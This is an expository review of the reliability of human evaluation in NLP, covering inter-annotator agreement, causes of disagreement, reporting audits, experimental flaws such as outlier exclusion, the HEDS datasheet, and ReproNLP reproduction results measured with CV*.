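One possible reason for a low kappa is that the judges often gave different verdicts. However, one pair of judges who assessed 100 answers had a kappa of 0.29 even though they differed on only eight.

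The reader also has to assume that when two judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong. This is true when the question is whether a manual supports an instruction, but two judges who disagree about which answer they would rather receive may both be right.

Any mistakes must then carry through to the published score, which random ones may not do if the panel is large.

Finally, disagreement matters only if it damages something the study needs. A team that compares two models' averages can tolerate unreliable verdicts on single answers if it has enough judges and prompts, but a team that uses each verdict to decide whether to block an answer needs each one to be reliable.

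These assumptions all hold when two judges check drug doses and often contradict each other, but few hold when fifty readers say which poem they prefer.

### Finding the cause of disagreement

Low agreement can come from vague guidelines, careless judges, hard items or real differences of view. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues found several of these causes in a project where 24 students labelled the opinions and feelings expressed in TED talks (*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, 2026). Some students had limited English, and others seem to have been tired. The guidelines didn't specify whether to label what a sentence stated or what it implied. In one long sentence, one student labelled "furious" and overlooked "absolutely", while another did the reverse.

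Disagreements over chatbot answers may more often reflect taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two large collections of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Judges disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second, and kappa, weighted by the size of each disagreement, was 0.27 and 0.39. The researchers then looked for causes in a sample of the disagreements, some of which had more than one:

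| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not judges' mistakes. But they assigned the causes themselves, and when they did so separately, they agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). They also can't fully tell from reading the answers whether a disagreement comes from taste or from vague guidelines. Two judges may disagree about length because their tastes differ, or because the guidelines didn't say whether the answer was for a beginner or an expert.

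A team can learn more by changing something and watching what happens to agreement. Each cause should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | The same judge rates the item again | The team clarifies the guidelines | The team compares groups of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague guidelines | Usually the same verdict, if the judge has settled on one reading | Agreement rises | No clear pattern |
| Careless judges | Different verdicts on many items | Little change | A few judges differ from everyone else |
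| Hard items | Different verdicts, mostly on the same items | Little change | Every group splits over the same items |
| Real differences of view | The same verdict | Agreement rises only if the guidelines impose one view | Judges agree within groups but not between them |

In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues asked 16 crowd workers to label 200 items, such as possibly offensive posts, and to label them again two weeks later. Two different workers gave an item different labels 33% of the time, and the same worker changed their label 26% of the time. Individual inconsistency could therefore account for much of the apparent disagreement between workers. The researchers had chosen items that earlier judges disagreed about, so both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary items.

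Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that these patterns would separate subjective items, on which people hold stable but different views, from ambiguous ones, on which they waver. Two experts sorted the items by hand, but their categories did not match the patterns in the workers' labels. The experts barely agreed with each other on two of the four tasks (kappa 0.02 and 0.11), so the problem may be their categories. Repeat ratings still show how much of the disagreement could come from unstable judgments, even if they can't explain the disagreement on each item.

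Judges can also review their own reasons. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people decided whether one sentence followed from another, wrote down why, and later assessed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own. In that review, they judged that 188 of the 500 items contained an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used these data to estimate how much of the error came from the items and how much from the judges. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, items varied more than judges did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When only labels that a judge later rejected counted, items hardly varied (0.05) and judges varied a great deal (1.19). The estimates for judges are rough because there were only four. Still, an analyst who treats the consensus as the truth may blame hard items for disagreements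 that come from settled differences between people.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal views, and their kappa (a version for more than two judges) was 0.20. The second group applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third had only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15, so a definition alone did not help. The second group's result shows that guidelines can produce agreement, but not that the first group was confused. Members of the first group may have understood the question but held different views, while the second group had to set their own views aside to follow the guidelines.

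**Groups of judges.** Suppose six beginners and six experienced users compare a long and a short answer to each of many printer questions. The beginners always prefer the long answer, and the experienced users always prefer the short one. Two judges picked at random will agree only 45% of the time, slightly less than chance, although each group is unanimous. The team will discover this only if it has recorded the judges' experience. Recording their age or gender instead might reveal nothing. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites work on hate speech in which several demographic traits predicted people's labels poorly, but their social media habits and opinions about online abuse helped a great deal.

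### Keeping disagreement or setting one standard

Researchers who call themselves perspectivists argue that a team should keep disagreement and study it instead of averaging it away. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that two or more verdicts on the same text can be equally plausible, and that discarding all but one loses information. A developer who sees only the majority label "harmless", for example, would not learn that 30% of people find a joke insulting. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a judge far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may belong to the community the text is about and understand it better than the other judges.

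They also criticise assumptions on their own side. Perspectivists often treat demographic groups as the source of disagreement when other experiences matter more. They want to keep every honest view, but low agreement is a common warning sign of spam, so they need another way to detect it, such as checking whether each judge's answers are consistent with one another. Perspectivists also rarely say where acceptable disagreement ends, although some limit is needed. A picture of a painted bird could reasonably be labelled "bird" or "painting", but not "cat". Most perspectivists still test their models against a majority vote.

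The argument for a single standard depends on how the ratings will be used. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a social media company, which has to apply the same content policy to everyone. A model trained on its moderators' personal opinions would enforce those opinions instead of the company's policy. If the moderators follow a written standard, the company can treat disagreement as a sign that someone has misapplied a rule or that the rule is unclear, and it can fix either problem. Outsiders can also read the standard and object to it. A small panel can apply the standard, though it could not show how public opinion divides.

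Both camps object to giving judges little guidance and then taking a majority vote, a common practice that imposes an unstated standard. The choice between the camps depends mostly on whether the question has the same right answer whoever is judging. A dose is right or wrong, so a team should investigate disagreement about it until it finds the error. For a question about tone, choosing a single standard is a policy decision, and a team that hasn't made that decision should report how the judges' opinions divide.

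### High agreement on the wrong thing

If every judge picks the longer answer, kappa and alpha are both 1, even though the judgments only show which answer is longer. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't reveal the problem, since a shared preference for length counts as a real difference between items.

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have relied partly on length. The document from the higher quality level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore kept the best documents and had the model rewrite the weaker ones at greater length. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these altered pairs. They preferred the better document in 43.7% of them, compared with 70.3% of the original pairs.

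The researchers used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference went with length. Let L be the advantage, in percentage points, that a document gains from being longer, and Q the advantage from everything else. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 before the change, and 50 + Q − L = 43.7 after it.

L is therefore 13.3 points and Q is 7.0, so about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better document was associated with its length. Length itself may not have caused that preference, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of the risks, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker documents in other ways. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for Q from 0.7 to 13.2 points. Even so, the strong agreement between the pooled ranking and the intended one is much less impressive when length can explain so much of it.

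In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers, experts and two language models also tended to favour longer answers, the experts least and GPT-4 most. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared answers in several languages, people favoured longer answers slightly more than language models did. Judges may use other shortcuts too. The students who labelled TED talks agreed with each other fairly well on which sentences in the entertainment talks were evaluative, but much less well with a trained linguist. This is only weak evidence that the students were wrong, because it comes from one linguist's view of 40 sentences.

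A team can test for a shortcut by changing the suspected feature while keeping the substance the same. For the printer assistant, it could add a few harmless sentences to half of the answers, chosen at random, and see whether the judges prefer the padded ones. It could also reverse one instruction in an otherwise good answer. If all the judges still approve of the answer, their agreement is not evidence that the instructions work.

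## What published studies leave out or get wrong

The team comparing models A and B can test its judges by padding an answer or reversing an instruction, but readers have to rely on the paper's description of the evaluation.

### What papers report

Two audits from June 2026 measured how much researchers disclose. Mei and colleagues used keywords and language models to pick out 1,891 of 9,172 papers from language processing conferences of 2023 to 2025 that seemed to include a human evaluation of long-form text. They confirmed that 284 papers in a sample from 2024 and 2025 qualified, then checked each for 20 details about the evaluation. They gave credit for any information about a detail, however thin. Even so, the median paper reported 7 of the 20. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

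Almost every paper (98%) named what the judges assessed, 85% gave the number of items and 77% gave the number of judges. Among papers that gave these numbers, the medians were 170 items and three judges. About half described the judges' guidelines, and about half explained their choice of criteria. Fewer than half (46%) reported how well the judges agreed. Just under 10% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval, and no team used a power analysis to choose its sample size.

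Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, covered more years and more kinds of work. They counted annotation tasks instead of papers, because one study may use experts to label a dataset and crowd workers to rate outputs. A task is any job in which people label, rate or write text under one set of instructions. They used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers usually reported where the judges came from (90.4% of tasks) and how many items they handled (86.0%). They reported training for only 18.7% of tasks and the judges' command of the language for 24.0%, and released guidelines for 34.1%.

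The two audits defined some details differently, which explains part of the gap between their figures. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted any statement of who the judges were, such as "students", as information about recruitment, while Mei and colleagues looked for a recruitment platform and found one in only 35% of papers. Mei and colleagues were less strict about guidelines, accepting any description of the instructions, whereas Kunilovskaya and colleagues asked whether someone could repeat the work from the published material.

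Throughout the period, researchers also documented their evaluations of model output less thoroughly than their datasets. They more often left out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control, perhaps because a dataset is often a paper's main product, while an evaluation may get only a paragraph near the end. But that paragraph often supports the paper's central claim that a new model is better than an old one.

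### What a reader can no longer check

Each omission removes the evidence for one step in the reasoning from the ratings to the claim. The proportions in the table come from Mei and colleagues.

| Missing detail | Papers without it | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 48% | Whether the judges all answered the same question |
| Reason for choosing the criteria | 48% | Whether the criteria matter for the claimed use |
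| Number of items | 15% | Whether the result would probably hold for other prompts |
| Number of judges | 23% | Whether another panel would probably give the same result |
| Recruitment platform | 65% | Which wider group the judges might represent |
| Payment | 71% | Whether the judges had a reason to rush |
| Picture or code of the interface | 72% | Whether the judges could easily enter what they meant |
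| Agreement | 54% | Whether one judge's verdict on an item is reliable |
| How the team settled disagreements | 70% | Whether a final verdict is a majority, an average or one person's choice |
| Filtering of ratings | 94% | Whether the discarded ratings would change the winner |
| Standard error or similar | 90% | Whether the difference is larger than chance would produce |

Suppose the team with models A and B reports the seven details that papers most often include. Readers learn that three students rated answers to 100 prompts for usefulness, why the team chose usefulness, what the guidelines were, and that alpha was 0.4. A leads by 3.9 to 3.7. Readers still can't calculate the standard error, because it depends on how much the students differed in their preference for A. If they hardly differed, it could be as low as 0.099, and the lead would be significant. If they differed as much as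 in the earlier calculation, it would be 0.175, and the lead would not be significant. Readers can't infer how much the students differed in this preference from alpha, because alpha also falls when one student is stricter than another.

Nor can the readers tell whether there was once a fourth student whose ratings the team threw away.

Reviews of medical research describe similar problems. Mei and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Awasthi and colleagues, *Human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, as evidence that evaluation procedures in the field lack standardisation. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024), which covers 142 studies, also found gaps in reliability. According to a 2026 review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, judges' knowledge and their reading of the criteria can influence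 results, and studies use different questions, scales and forms of interaction. These differences make the findings hard to combine. If one hospital's doctors rate a model's advice 4.2 for "safety" and another's rate it 3.1, a reader needs both sets of guidelines to know whether the doctors disagreed about the model or understood "safety" differently.

### How accurate the audits are

Both audits rely on judgments, so they share some of the weaknesses they look for. Mei and colleagues split the papers among five readers and measured agreement on only five papers. On yes-or-no questions, three of the readers matched the two lead researchers' verdict 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. One lead researcher also rechecked 105 papers. Mei and colleagues later summarize their own study in a model paragraph, to show how briefly researchers can report such details. That paragraph gives the agreement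 on yes-or-no questions as 73% and the kappa as 0.54, which doesn't match their methods section.

The main result holds despite these limits. If the readers had wrongly credited papers with a detail 19% of the time, every detail would have appeared in at least 19% of papers, yet filtering appeared in only 6%. Their errors must have been rarer on such items. The readers also recorded "not reported" and "not applicable" as the same answer, which is a bigger problem. A team whose members rated the outputs themselves has no platform or payment to report, and a team that kept every rating has no filtering to describe. A fair target is therefore the 15 or 16 details that Mei and colleagues expect of most studies, and the median of 7 is less than half of that.

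Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against people's labels for 72 tasks from 41 papers. Gemini matched the agreed human labels about as well (alpha 0.61) as two people matched each other (0.59). But the researchers had begun with 61 papers and dropped those that were hardest to divide into tasks, so they tested Gemini on the easier ones.

Gemini's accuracy also varied between details. It agreed with the final human label 87.5% of the time (alpha 0.69) on whether a task involved training, so the 18.7% figure is fairly dependable. It agreed 71.9% of the time (alpha 0.43) on whether guidelines were available, and two people agreed with each other only 66.2% of the time (alpha 0.33), so the 34.1% figure for guidelines could easily be several points off. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the disagreement is partly due to papers often describing procedures too loosely for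 two readers to reach the same answer.

They also chose papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation". Researchers who mention their judges in the abstract may also describe them more fully, so the true reporting rates could be lower.

### Asking researchers for the missing details

Researchers may have trained their judges carefully and cut the description to save space. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against assuming that an unreported step was skipped. Finding out requires asking the researchers, which Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) did for *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*. They wanted to repeat published evaluations and needed to know exactly how the original teams had run them.

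Researchers searched one leading conference and one journal, from 2018 to 2022, for papers that contained both "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. They set aside 61, including some that only discussed human evaluation, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than $2,000 in payments to judges, which left 116. They estimated that fewer than 5% of these were repeatable from public information alone. In 37 of the 116 they couldn't tell what kind of people the judges were, and in 59 they couldn't tell how many there were.

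They then wrote to a researcher from each of the 116 papers, asking for the outputs shown to the judges, the form the judges filled in, details about the judges and the total cost. After reminders, 45 replied. Sixteen of them couldn't send the outputs or the interface, usually because a graduate student had left and nobody had kept the files. Eight exchanges stalled, and one evaluation was too different from the rest. The other 20 researchers sent enough for a detailed analysis of their papers, which contained 28 experiments. Even after several rounds of questions, eight of those experiments, from five papers, still lacked necessary details.

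Belz and colleagues report that 13% of papers were fit for repetition but don't show the calculation. The figure matches the 15 papers with complete information out of the 116 whose researchers they contacted (12.9%). Using the 20 papers that reached the detailed analysis instead of the 15 would give 17%, and dividing the 15 by the original 177 papers would give 8.5%.

The 13% figure reflects both lost information and unanswered email. The 71 researchers who never replied may have had perfect records, though readers can't use records that nobody sends. Among those who did reply, the share is a third.

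According to the replies, none of the 28 experiments had included a proper training session for the judges, and only one had included a practice session. When a paper didn't mention training, then, it was usually because the study hadn't provided any. Some teams had overstated their judges' expertise, calling them "expert annotators" in the paper but explaining, when asked, that they were graduate students or colleagues. In the audit by Mei and colleagues, half of the papers that described their judges said that they were domain experts, but the auditors could not check this.

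### Errors in running the experiments

A complete description doesn't help if the experiment was run differently. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) report on work from the same project. They studied six of the experiments closely enough to run them again, and found a flaw in every one. They don't name the papers, and they illustrate most of the flaws with invented summaries of basketball games.

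One flaw was in a command that prepared a task for crowd workers. The workers were to compare texts from a baseline, three new systems and a person, but the command gave system 2's file for system 3 as well. Anyone who ran it would show the workers system 2's text twice and leave out system 3's.

Suppose these workers would rate system 2 at 3.5 on average and system 3 at 4.0. With the faulty command, both would score about 3.5, and the researchers would report that system 3 brought no improvement. If system 3 were worse, the error would raise its score. Similar averages are common, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the error, even if the paper correctly reported the numbers of judges and items, the guidelines and the agreement between judges.

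In this case the researchers told Thomson and colleagues that they had introduced the mistake when writing up their code, and that the command they had run did not contain it. The published scores may therefore be sound, although anyone who followed the instructions would have got different ones. A simple test that the systems' files differ would have caught the mistake.

Another program recorded the factual errors that judges marked in a text, but kept only the last one marked in each sentence. In the basketball example, a judge marks four errors, two of them in the same sentence, and the program counts three. A system with several errors in each of a few long sentences would therefore look more accurate than one with the same number of errors spread over more sentences.

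**Discarding the ratings that disagree.** Researchers sometimes have good reason to remove a judge who clicked at random. But in a seventh experiment, which Thomson and colleagues include as an example in addition to the six, the researchers removed individual ratings for being too far from the other ratings of the same item. They dropped any rating more than one median absolute deviation (MAD) from the item's median rating. The MAD is the median distance of the ratings from that median. The table applies this rule to Thomson and colleagues' example, in which four judges rate the fluency of three sentences from 0 to 2.

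| Sentence | Ratings | Median | MAD | Ratings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Thomson and colleagues give 0.75 as the deviation for the first sentence. This is the mean distance, not the median, but the same ratings are excluded either way. The exclusions raise that sentence's average from 1.25 to 1.67. On the third sentence, the judges used the whole scale, but the ratings left after the exclusions are identical. Alpha for the three sentences, with each disagreement weighted by the square of its size, rises from −0.20 to −0.01.

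The effect is much larger over many items. If four judges choose 0, 1 or 2 at random for thousands of sentences, alpha is zero, as it should be. The one-MAD rule would then discard 22% of the ratings and raise alpha to 0.53. A reader who saw only the 0.53 would take it for moderate agreement, even though the ratings were random. The rule creates this apparent agreement by removing the ratings that differ from the others.

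The usual convention is to drop only ratings more than three median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median, which would keep all twelve ratings in the table. But Thomson and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to look for outliers among four ratings. If three judges give a 2 and the fourth gives a 1, the MAD is zero, so even this more cautious rule drops the only rating that disagrees with the others.

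They discovered the exclusions when they tried to recalculate the paper's results from the raw ratings and got different numbers. Other teams excluded ratings less systematically. One removed people whose answers seemed too far from what the researchers expected, without recording a cutoff. Another based its final results only on the ratings of the person it considered most experienced.

Some flaws arose when judges entered their ratings or when researchers wrote up the results. In one interface, judges had to count the sentences in a text and type one score for each, separated by commas, and some typed two scores for three sentences. One paper reported 50 items for each of two conditions when there were 25.

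Six experiments are too few to show how common such errors are across the field. Some of these errors also matter more than others. A wrong item count may not change how the systems rank, while a wrong file can reverse the ranking. The sample probably doesn't exaggerate the problem, though, because these teams had kept their files and were willing to share them, and Thomson and colleagues see no reason to expect fewer mistakes from other teams.

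Peer reviewers rarely catch errors in an experiment's code, interface or data. Reiter points out in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* that reviewers usually can't see the code or try the interface, and have little time to study data files when they do get them. Teams therefore gain little in review by checking their scripts carefully.

### Datasheets, checklists and preregistration

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduced HEDS, a fixed set of questions for researchers to answer about their human evaluation. It is designed for any single experiment in language processing, meaning one set of comparable systems that judges assess under one design. A second version followed in 2022.

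*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) revises the datasheet's questions, following its use in many repeat experiments. The datasheet now has five parts, which cover the paper and its resources, the systems, the outputs and judges, the quality criteria, and ethics. Researchers fill in the criteria part once for each criterion, giving both the name that the judges saw and the matching standard name from the QCET taxonomy. Several broad questions are now narrower. For example, version 2.0 had a question about what kind of evaluators took part, which version 3.0 replaces with separate questions about whether they were experts in the field, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them, and whether any of them were the researchers themselves. A team that reports using expert annotators must therefore also report whether it already knew them.

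Completing the sheet takes time. Shimorina and Belz (2022) call the work "substantial", and Belz and Thomson agree, though they say it decreases with practice. The new version is an online form that researchers can export as an appendix. A completed sheet may still be ambiguous, because people who know their own experiment tend not to notice what they have left out. Belz and colleagues suggest asking an outsider to fill in the sheet from the paper and seeing where they get stuck.

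Since 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences dominate the field, has required every team to complete a shorter form, the Responsible NLP Checklist. It has questions on limitations, data, computation and the use of human annotators. Mei and colleagues note that researchers fill in such checklists themselves and that reviewers seldom verify the answers.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved when the checklist arrived. They scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported, so a study with a single judge was not penalised for omitting agreement between judges. They fitted a trend to the scores before 2022 and allowed for a jump and a change of slope in that year. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, went up slightly in 2022, and then kept rising, but more slowly than before. Scores for dataset building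 levelled off at about the same time, so the growing number of poorly documented model evaluations does not fully explain the slowdown.

This comparison shows no clear benefit, but it is a weak test. It compares four years with four years, and there is no similar field without a checklist to compare against. The ACL based its checklist on one that NeurIPS, another large conference, had introduced a year earlier, so some researchers may have changed their habits before 2022. The early rise might also have slowed anyway, once teams had added the details that were easiest to report.

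A datasheet or checklist that a team fills in after seeing the results doesn't show when the team made its decisions. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers deposit a dated plan before they collect any ratings. The plan fixes the items, the number of judges, the rules for excluding people or ratings, and the analysis. Belz and Thomson recommend completing HEDS at that stage and recording any later changes. If the team with models A and B had registered a minimum reading time of 40 seconds, a reader could check whether the judge it removed had been too fast. The researchers who used the one-MAD rule might still have used it after preregistering, but they would have had to write it down first, and a colleague might have objected.

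A dated plan would not have caught the wrong file for system 3. For such errors, Thomson and colleagues recommend a pilot, a second researcher to review the code, menus instead of typed scores, and software that builds results tables directly from the data. They also want researchers to share the raw ratings by default, with the judges' identities removed. They cite a study of trials submitted to a medical journal. The editor found false data or other flaws in 44% of the trials that came with individual patients' data and in 2% of those without it.

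For the comparison of A and B, the raw ratings would be a file of 600 numbers, each with a code for the judge and one for the prompt. A reader could use the file to calculate the standard error, check whether five refusals account for the whole lead, and see how the lead changes when the first judge's ratings are removed.

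## What happens when an evaluation is repeated

A reader who has the raw ratings can check the team's arithmetic, but can't tell whether three other judges would also have put A ahead. To find out, someone has to run the evaluation again with new judges, which researchers call a reproduction.

Most of the evidence comes from ReproHum, a British-funded project in which labs around the world reran published human evaluations. The labs reported their results from 2023 to 2025 at ReproNLP, a yearly event for such reruns. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) collects results for 26 quality criteria from 18 papers published between 2018 and 2022.

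### How the labs reran the evaluations

The organisers used only papers whose researchers had agreed to take part and supplied detailed information. Few researchers could do that when asked, so the sample probably favours careful work. Some of the 2023 reruns covered two or three criteria, but in 2024 and 2025 each rerun by the project's labs covered one criterion on one dataset. The organisers planned for two different labs to rerun each experiment. The labs showed new judges the original outputs and asked them the original question. They sent any queries to the organisers and were not to contact the original researchers or discuss their reruns with each other.

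In the first round, the organisers tried to copy every detail of the original evaluations. Belz and Thomson (2024) explain in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* that they abandoned this as infeasible, and argue that a sound evaluation should give similar results despite minor differences. Some differences were unavoidable. For *ReproHum #0124-03* (Mahamood, 2024), which repeated a study of how clearly texts express data, Mahamood had to rebuild a missing database and recruited 60 judges from a different crowd platform. Their average scores were within 0.3 of the originals on a seven-point scale, and the original conclusions about clarity held.

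### Three ways to compare two runs

Researchers can check how close the scores from the original and repeated evaluations are, whether they rise and fall together across systems, or whether the systems rank in the same order. The ReproNLP organisers measure all three.

For closeness they use CV*, a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples. *RecourseBench* (2026), which borrows the measure for another branch of machine learning, gives the formula. As a percentage, it is

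CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s*/|m|,

where n is the number of runs, m is the mean of their scores and s* is an unbiased estimate of the scores' standard deviation. A CV* of zero means identical scores.

Yao and colleagues (2022) built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Five judges rated its readability at 4.71 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and five new judges rated it at 3.85. The calculation has four steps:

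1. Subtract 1 from each score so that the scale starts at zero, which gives 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Take their mean, 3.28.
3. Take their sample standard deviation, 0.608, and divide it by 0.798, because a standard deviation from only two values is too low on average. This gives 0.762.
4. Multiply 0.762/3.28 by 1.125 (the correction for n = 2) and by 100, which gives 26.14.

With two runs, CV* is 99.7 times the difference between the scores divided by their mean, which is almost exactly the difference as a percentage of the mean. Shifting the scores first matters, because without that step CV* would be 20.0. Mahamood did not shift the scores and reports 0.41 for a pair for which Belz and Thomson report 0.51.

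Belz and colleagues call a CV* of up to about 10 good, about 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They based these bands on the reruns collected so far, so the bands describe what is usual, not how much error a study can tolerate. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) reports that typical values in biology are under 10% for enzyme tests and over 300% for measurements of virus concentration. It also recommends calculating CV* from at least three scores, because two give a less reliable estimate.

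Correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r uses the scores, while Spearman's ρ uses only their ranks. The third measure is the share of system pairs that keep their order. Three systems form three pairs, and six systems form 15.

| Source of the questions and answers | Original | Rerun | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| Baseline system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |
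| People | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |

The new judges gave everything lower marks, and CV* averaged 25.85, which is medium. But all three pairs kept their order, and Pearson's r was 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. In an earlier rerun of the same evaluation, by a lab outside the project, CV* averaged 4.79 and the order was also unchanged. The result is more reliable as evidence of which system is more readable than of whether 4.71 is a typical score. Belz and Thomson argue that in many contexts the order matters most.

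### When the order held and when it changed

Hosking and Lapata (2021) compared four systems that paraphrase questions. Judges saw two paraphrases and chose the one closer in meaning to the original question. Scores could range from −100, for a system that lost every comparison, to +100, for one that won them all. The evaluation was repeated twice, with 120 judges each time. The best system scored 58 in the original evaluation and 57 in both reruns, and the worst scored −39, −46 and −45. All six pairs of systems kept their order across the three runs, and CV* averaged 4.11.

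Reif and colleagues (2022) tested systems that rewrite a sentence in a more positive tone. Six judges used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much of the meaning each rewrite kept, apart from the intended change of tone. The original paper showed the scores only in a bar chart, so Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0669-08*, recovered them by counting pixels.

| Source of the rewrites | Original | Rerun |
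|---|---|---|
| Model asked only to paraphrase | 90.29 | 45.81 |
| Older system based on translation | 86.76 | 73.32 |
| Reif and colleagues' method | 86.47 | 65.10 |
| Older system based on reinforcement learning | 85.29 | 68.24 |
| People | 85.29 | 74.81 |
| Model with a simple prompt | 69.71 | 49.44 |

The paraphrasing model, the best system in the original evaluation, came last in the rerun, and only 6 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order. That count makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was, because reversing two systems with nearly equal scores counts as much as reversing two with very different scores. Four of the original scores lie within 1.5 points of each other, including one exact tie, and two of them differ by a single pixel. But the paraphrasing model's fall accounts for five of the nine lost pairs, and such small differences don't explain it.

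Reif and colleagues concluded that judges rated their method about the same as human rewrites and the two older systems. In the rerun, the human rewrites scored almost ten points higher than the method, and both older systems also beat it. The original judges were professionals who had first practised on ten examples and asked questions about the instructions. Onderková and colleagues had to use crowd workers without this session, and suspect that this caused the different result. They also suggest that people may expect more of AI now than in 2021, when the original ratings were made. The crowd workers hardly agreed with each other (alpha 0.10), but the original paper gave no figure for comparison.

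August and colleagues (2022) asked two judges whether computer-written definitions of scientific terms contained factual errors. The judges could look things up online. The table gives the percentage of definitions with errors that both judges reported and the percentage with errors that either judge reported.

| System | Both judges, original | Both judges, rerun | Either judge, original | Either judge, rerun |
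|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 57 | 38 | 78 |
| GeDi | 33 | 51 | 52 | 78 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 | 86 | 78 |

The original judges found far more errors in DExperts' definitions than in SVM's, but by the stricter count, the new judges found slightly more in SVM's. Only one of the three pairs of systems kept its order, r was −0.33 and CV* averaged 58.71. Subtracting the stricter count from the looser one shows how often the judges in each run disagreed. The original two disagreed on 19% to 22% of each system's definitions, and the new two on 21% to 27%. Disagreement within each pair of judges gave little indication that the two pairs would reach such different results.

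### Which properties went with closer results

Belz and colleagues looked for features shared by the evaluations that gave similar results when repeated. They report that scores were closer when the evaluations used more judges, fewer response options, or relative instead of direct ratings.

The clearest pattern is in the number of judges. Of the 14 criteria with at least seven judges in every run for which the number is known, 13 had a CV* below 23. Of the 11 criteria with two to six judges, only three did. Those three had values of 2.83, 7.18 and 9.89, and all came from a 2022 evaluation of dialogue summaries by Lin and colleagues, which used three judges.

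The evidence for fewer response options is weaker. According to the table in the 2025 report, judges had three options or fewer for seven of the nine criteria with a CV* below 11, and three of those seven are again from Lin and colleagues' study. But judges also had three options or fewer for most of the criteria with a higher CV*. Overall, CV* was below 11 for 7 of the 17 criteria with three options or fewer, and for 2 of the 9 with more.

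For relative rating, CV* averaged 16.35 across 11 criteria, against 23.06 across ten criteria with direct rating. However, the relative evaluations usually had many more judges. Splitting the same results by the number of judges removes the advantage:

| Judges | Relative rating, average CV* | Direct rating, average CV* |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more | 13.1 (9 criteria) | 7.0 (2 criteria) |
| Fewer than seven | 31.0 (2 criteria) | 27.1 (8 criteria) |

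These averages show that the overall ones can't establish that relative rating is better, but they don't show that direct rating is better either, because two of them rest on only two criteria each. The apparent effect of panel size may reflect how hard the questions are, since researchers tend to give simple questions to large crowds and hard ones to a few people. Belz and colleagues also observed that mentally demanding tasks repeated less well. August and colleagues' study fits that explanation, because with two judges the same three systems kept their order in both reruns for fluency but not for factual errors.

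CV* also favours relative rating for a reason unrelated to how well the order of the systems repeats. If new judges are stricter, all the direct ratings can fall, as they did for Yao and colleagues' system. Relative scores can't all fall together, because whenever one system loses a comparison, another wins it.

One of the relative-rating results depends on a guess that audio files were mixed up. In *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023), CV* for a study of synthetic speech averaged 41.08, but fell to 14.55 when the organisers swapped the labels of two speech systems in both reruns. They think a mix-up is likely, but don't know what happened. The later analysis uses the lower figure. With the higher one, the average for relative rating would be 18.8.

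Even all three properties together do not guarantee a stable result. Puduppully and Lapata (2021) asked crowd workers which of two basketball reports was better on grammar, coherence and conciseness. The original had 206 judges and the first rerun had 262. In both, a system that filled in fixed templates came last on all three criteria, but in the second rerun it came first on all three. CV* was between 20 and 23, so an average in the medium band can include a system that moves from worst to best.

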